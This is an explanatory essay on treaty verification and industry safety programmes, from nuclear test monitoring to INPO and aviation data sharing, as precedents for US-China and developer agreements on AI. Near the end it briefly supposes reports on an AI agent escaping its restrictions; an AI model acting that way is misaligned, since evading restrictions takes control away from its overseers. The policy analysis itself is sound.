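In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tested monitoring equipment together, an approach researchers now suggest for AI. Each set off an underground nuclear explosion while the other's scientists measured it. This case and those that followed differ in what the rivals shared, who checked compliance, what the consequences of cheating were, and whether the cooperation lasted.

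### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. More than a decade later, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, because they disagreed over how to verify it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Soviets wanted to measure the shaking of the ground from far away. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows the size of the explosion.

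The choice mattered because the strength of seismic waves depends on the rock. A bomb of a given size produces stronger waves at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site, than in Nevada, so analysts who ignored the difference overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of probable violations based partly on such estimates.

The two governments agreed to try both methods on the same explosions. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that each side would demonstrate its preferred method at the other's test site, and both teams took their own instruments to both tests, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Soviets let the Americans bring a drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. The Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to try out the monitors (Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists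 Have Front-Row Seat*).

After the second test, the White House declared CORRTEX effective and "nonintrusive" (Reagan Library, 1988). It was judging its own method, but the Soviets accepted enough of the argument for the two sides to agree on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, so although the experiment settled the technical dispute, nobody found out how well the rules would have deterred cheating.

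### Why a state might refuse inspectors

Few rivals let each other's inspectors in, even though an arms race is expensive for both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where a state's bases are weak, and the other side could use that knowledge in a war. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere.

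In their model, one state may arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection. An agreement is possible if a state can safely accept inspections that give a 70% chance, but not if it can safely accept only 40%, however much both states would save. Gan's model of a pause also puts an upper limit on monitoring, but that limit comes from the price of monitoring rather than from what it reveals.

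How much monitoring a treaty needs depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when a rival already has a hundred. Inspections are unnecessary when a state can see enough without its rival's help. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

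Iraq is the most troubling of these cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office because it was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, which gave him good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems.

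Coe and Vaynman show that governments in very different settings worried about this trade-off, but it is harder to show that it was decisive in each case. The arms races they study account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but they are not a random sample. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. That fits the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev had recently come to power in the Soviet Union.

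### Missile inspections and what followed them

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't count them reliably. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The treaty instead gave inspectors access to a limited set of sites. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor would check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

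Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years, 1,846 of them Soviet. Over 13 years, the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviets and their successors 540 (US State Department, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). Each side could have up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories to watch what left it. Roland Lajoie, who led the American team at the first Soviet missile elimination, recalled that several inspectors sheltered inside the missile's canister when a rainstorm interrupted the measuring (Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*).

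The inspections ended as planned on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* gives the American account of what came next. Russia began secretly developing a banned missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and short-range tests from a mobile one. Russia did both with the same missile. Each test looked permissible, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied breaking the treaty.

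Continued inspections might have deterred Russia from violating the INF Treaty, but inspectors had only ever had access to declared sites, and a different design bureau developed the new missile. American intelligence detected the missile without inspectors, though slowly. The United States first raised the matter in 2013, and a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission in 2016 made no progress (Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in 2019, which also freed Russia from it.

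Penalties do little to deter cheating if they come only after the cheat has finished building. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. The record of the INF treaty supports that claim, but the treaty did remove a whole class of missiles, and neither side is known to have built new ones for well over a decade after signing it.

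### Limits that outlived their inspectors

START I, in force from 1994, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules. In its first seven years, the Americans carried out 335 inspections and the Russians 243, and the two sides exchanged full lists of their forces every six months (Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*). The treaty expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, took effect 14 months later and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads.

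New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two had carried out 328 when both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Russia later refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended its participation in the treaty. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would return (Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*). The United States called the suspension legally invalid and penalized Russia by withholding information about American forces.

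Russia seems to have stayed close to the limits anyway. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American findings that Russia carried out no large-scale activity above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. So the limits lasted three years after Russia stopped cooperating. American satellites and other intelligence could still have revealed a large increase. Both countries had also planned their forces around the treaty, so restraint took little effort in the short term.

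The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government apparently never replied. Six months later the two countries were not negotiating a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Trump wants China to join any new agreement, and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller (Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026)).

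New START ended because of an unrelated war, not because of poor monitoring. China similarly suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing could also fail over unrelated disputes, even if all the monitoring worked.

### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

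The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and Russia admitted the military cause only in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later defected, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. This is one man's account, but it suggests that the lack of inspectors both let the Soviet Union cheat and kept American restraint from influencing people who didn't believe in it.

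Negotiators spent six years on a verification system for the convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that the proposed inspections wouldn't catch a country determined to cheat but might expose secrets from drug companies and defensive research. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections would have revealed too little about cheating to justify the other information they exposed.

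The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who work for an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants, where the host can cover equipment or papers unrelated to the treaty.

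The inspectors have been much less successful with weapons that countries don't declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine again. In March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet design, against a former Russian spy in England, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stockpile. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, but none ever has. Syria lost its voting rights in the organisation for cheating, and several governments imposed sanctions on it.

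Inspectors are only part of the reason the chemical treaty has a better record than the biological one. Chemical weapons are also easier to detect, because an army needs tonnes of them and a factory to make them, while a small laboratory can grow a biological weapon from a single vial. The chemical treaty also came after the Cold War, when the countries with the largest stockpiles wanted to get rid of them.

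### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Rivals have occasionally shared the design of a safety device. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from setting off the weapon. It then shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from preventing an unauthorised explosion, and that early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. Soviet engineers built their own locks, though it is hard to tell how much the American designs helped them.

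Later governments were more reluctant. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the Clinton administration had decided against sharing the technology with China, for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials debated whether to give it to Pakistan, whose arsenal many of them considered vulnerable to terrorists. The fear of revealing too much again weighed against sharing, as did legal limits on helping other countries with nuclear weapons. Pakistan also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling its weapons. The United States gave Pakistan other help with security instead.

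Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought it was a mistake to keep nuclear weapon locks secret. He argued that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with locks, whatever its relations with the United States, because everyone would suffer if somebody used a weapon without permission. However, good locks might make a government more comfortable spreading its weapons among more units, a form of risk compensation. That would cancel the benefit only if the extra weapons added at least as much danger as the locks removed.

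The dispute was largely about how much had to be shared. Describing a lock shows a rival that the problem can be solved and roughly how, and the rival can then build a version it trusts. Handing over a modern lock reveals more about the sender's weapons and requires the receiver to trust a part it didn't make. AI developers face a similar choice between publishing a training method, as Anthropic did with constitutional AI, and supplying a finished safeguard that works inside a rival's model.

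### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 happened after a safety lesson failed to spread from one nuclear plant to another. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and its operators had misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. When a valve stuck there, they made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

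The US nuclear power industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to make sure that safety lessons spread between companies. Every company that ran a US nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team watches the plant's work for around two weeks, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5.

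Operators have several reasons to avoid a poor grade. INPO gathers their chief executives in private and tells them how their plants compare. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reinforces both pressures because it can shut a plant.

*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), a study of the US nuclear industry's safety body, INPO, describes the case of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years, and its owner did little. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board, and its top executives left. Peer pressure had little effect until the regulator made the problem impossible to ignore.

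Unplanned automatic shutdowns at US nuclear plants fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator had also tightened its rules and operators were gaining experience. Shutdowns are also expensive, so companies had a reason to avoid them even without INPO. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

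INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the same Ohio plant, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the regulator catching it. The public also cannot see INPO's plant reports. This helps operators speak frankly to each other, but outsiders have to trust the result.

### Chemical companies without a regulator behind them

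The chemical industry's programme also followed a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry association adopted the programme, called Responsible Care, in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and contact with local communities. For more than a decade, the association neither required outside checks on whether members followed the codes nor expelled companies for poor performance.

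In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. They used mandatory reports of toxic releases from more than 3,000 American plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and after it began, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a poor performer can join and benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

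The comparison could miss safety spillovers. If members' methods had spread to non-members, both groups would have improved, and the programme would have looked less effective than it was. But such spillovers don't easily explain why members did worse.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated in one 2013 paper that membership raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. In another, they estimated that it reduced accidents by nearly 70%. Both results depend on statistical methods for separating the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. If the estimates are right, members worked hardest on the danger they shared. A large accident at one chemical plant brings protests and regulation to all of them, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people nearby.

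### What airlines tell each other

American aviation also learned from a warning that one airline didn't share with another. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing in the same place after the same misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's.

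Two years later the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports from anyone who sees a hazard. NASA runs it, so reports don't go straight to the regulator, and it removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days normally escapes a fine or suspension. Since 2007 airlines have also pooled data from their flight recorders and internal reports in a system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. No airline can use the pool to see how a particular rival performs.

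The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and the regulator, reported that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. From February 2009 to January 2025, accidents on American passenger airlines killed only two passengers.

Data sharing can't explain all of the fall in the risk of dying on a passenger flight. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk had fallen from one death per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Much of the fall came before the pooled database existed, and risk also fell in countries that had nothing like it. Engines became more reliable, cockpits gained automatic warnings about terrain and other aircraft, and crews trained in better simulators. Shared data probably helped people decide which of these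 improvements to make first, but that contribution is hard to separate from the effect of the improvements themselves.

The long safe period ended on 29 January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that aviation authorities already had data on 15,214 cases since October 2021 in which an airliner and a helicopter had come too close near the airport, but the authorities hadn't acted on it.

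### The cases side by side

| Case | What rivals shared | Who checked | What cheating cost | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment | Measurements of two explosions | Both sides' scientists | Not tested | One-off; the treaty took effect in 1990 |
| INF Treaty | Lists of missiles, access to sites | Each other's inspectors, until 2001 | Little for years, then American withdrawal | 1988–2019 |
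| START I and New START | Lists of forces, access to bases | Each other's inspectors and satellites | Loss of the other side's data | 1994–2009 and 2011–2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Promises | Nobody | Almost nothing | Still in force, after huge Soviet violations |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations, access to sites | International inspectors | Sanctions, loss of voting rights | Still in force, with some violations |
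| Nuclear locks | Basic designs | Nobody needed to | Not applicable | The United States later refused China and Pakistan |
| INPO | Faults, lessons, grades | Other operators, with a regulator behind them | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, possible shutdown | Since 1979 |
| Responsible Care | Codes of practice | At first, only the companies | Almost nothing | Since 1988, with mixed results |
| Aviation safety data | Incident reports, flight data | NASA, MITRE and the regulator | Penalties for breaking flight rules, with leniency for those who report | Since 1976 |

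The industry programmes have outlasted the nuclear treaties, perhaps because their members remained subject to one government. But survival is a poor measure of success, since the Biological Weapons Convention survived the largest violation in the table and Responsible Care continued while its members polluted more than comparable companies. These are also famous cases, and the many safety bodies and treaty proposals that achieved nothing are easier to overlook.

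### How far the cases carry over to AI

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did. Negotiators took seven years, with a long break, to reach the INF Treaty, and the length of an SS-20 missile did not change in that time. Even at the slower rate that Barnett of MIRI cites, the computing power needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 2,200 over seven years, so a limit on computing power could be obsolete before anyone signed it. The treaties did allow some adjustment, and the INF parties amended their inspection procedures 16 times in 13 years. An AI agreement would need to revise its limits as well as its procedures, and more often, though rules about reporting accidents would become outdated more slowly.

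Concealment is harder to compare, because some parts of AI are easy to detect, like battleships, and others are easy to hide, like germs. Satellites can find a large data centre, but a finished model fits on a portable drive. An agreement on training would therefore be more like the naval treaties and the INF Treaty, while an agreement on who may possess a dangerous model would face the problems of the Biological Weapons Convention.

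AI has both civilian and military uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for agreements on such technologies depend mostly on how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how widely armies and the civilian economy rely on the technology. Agreements are hardest to reach when the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because inspectors then have to see a great deal to learn anything. AI fits that description well. For example, the same chips can train a medical model or one that plans cyberattacks.

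Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to become easier when states can monitor each other without inspectors, or when a neutral third party does the checking. The newer methods for AI, such as power meters and devices that reveal only a hash, work on the same principle as the INF sensor, which identified a banned missile and revealed nothing else. An agreement could also start with commercial data centres, much as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of civilian plants but left out military bases where weapons work had reportedly taken place. That would protect military secrets, but a party that wanted to cheat would know where to hide its work. Governments also have reason to doubt that a third party will stay neutral, because the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq.

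The number of parties depends on which race an agreement is meant to slow. The United States and China could negotiate as two countries, as Washington and Moscow did, but a third country can quickly complicate talks, as in the argument over a successor to New START. Within the United States, a few leading developers could form something like INPO, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the closest example. INPO included every operator and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. The Authority would probably start without Meta or federal oversight, so it would look more like the early Responsible Care.

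INPO's members also had the advantage that in 1979 most of them held local monopolies on electricity, so a company that helped another run its reactor safely lost no customers. AI companies compete directly, as airlines do, which makes aviation the more encouraging precedent. But an airline's report of a near miss reveals little about its plans, while a report on how an AI agent escaped its restrictions may reveal how capable the agent is.

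The least certain part of the analogy is whether an accident at one developer hurts the others. After Three Mile Island, the regulator temporarily shut other reactors of the same make and imposed costly changes on the whole industry. But California sued only OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and a customer who lost confidence in OpenAI could switch to Anthropic. A worse accident might bring strict laws for all developers, and a catastrophe would harm them all directly. But companies respond to the losses they expect, and they may see a rival's moderate accident as an opportunity.

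Aviation and nuclear power also became safer because people studied accidents that the industry and the public survived. The same approach works for AI failures on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but not for a first accident so large that nobody could learn from it afterward.
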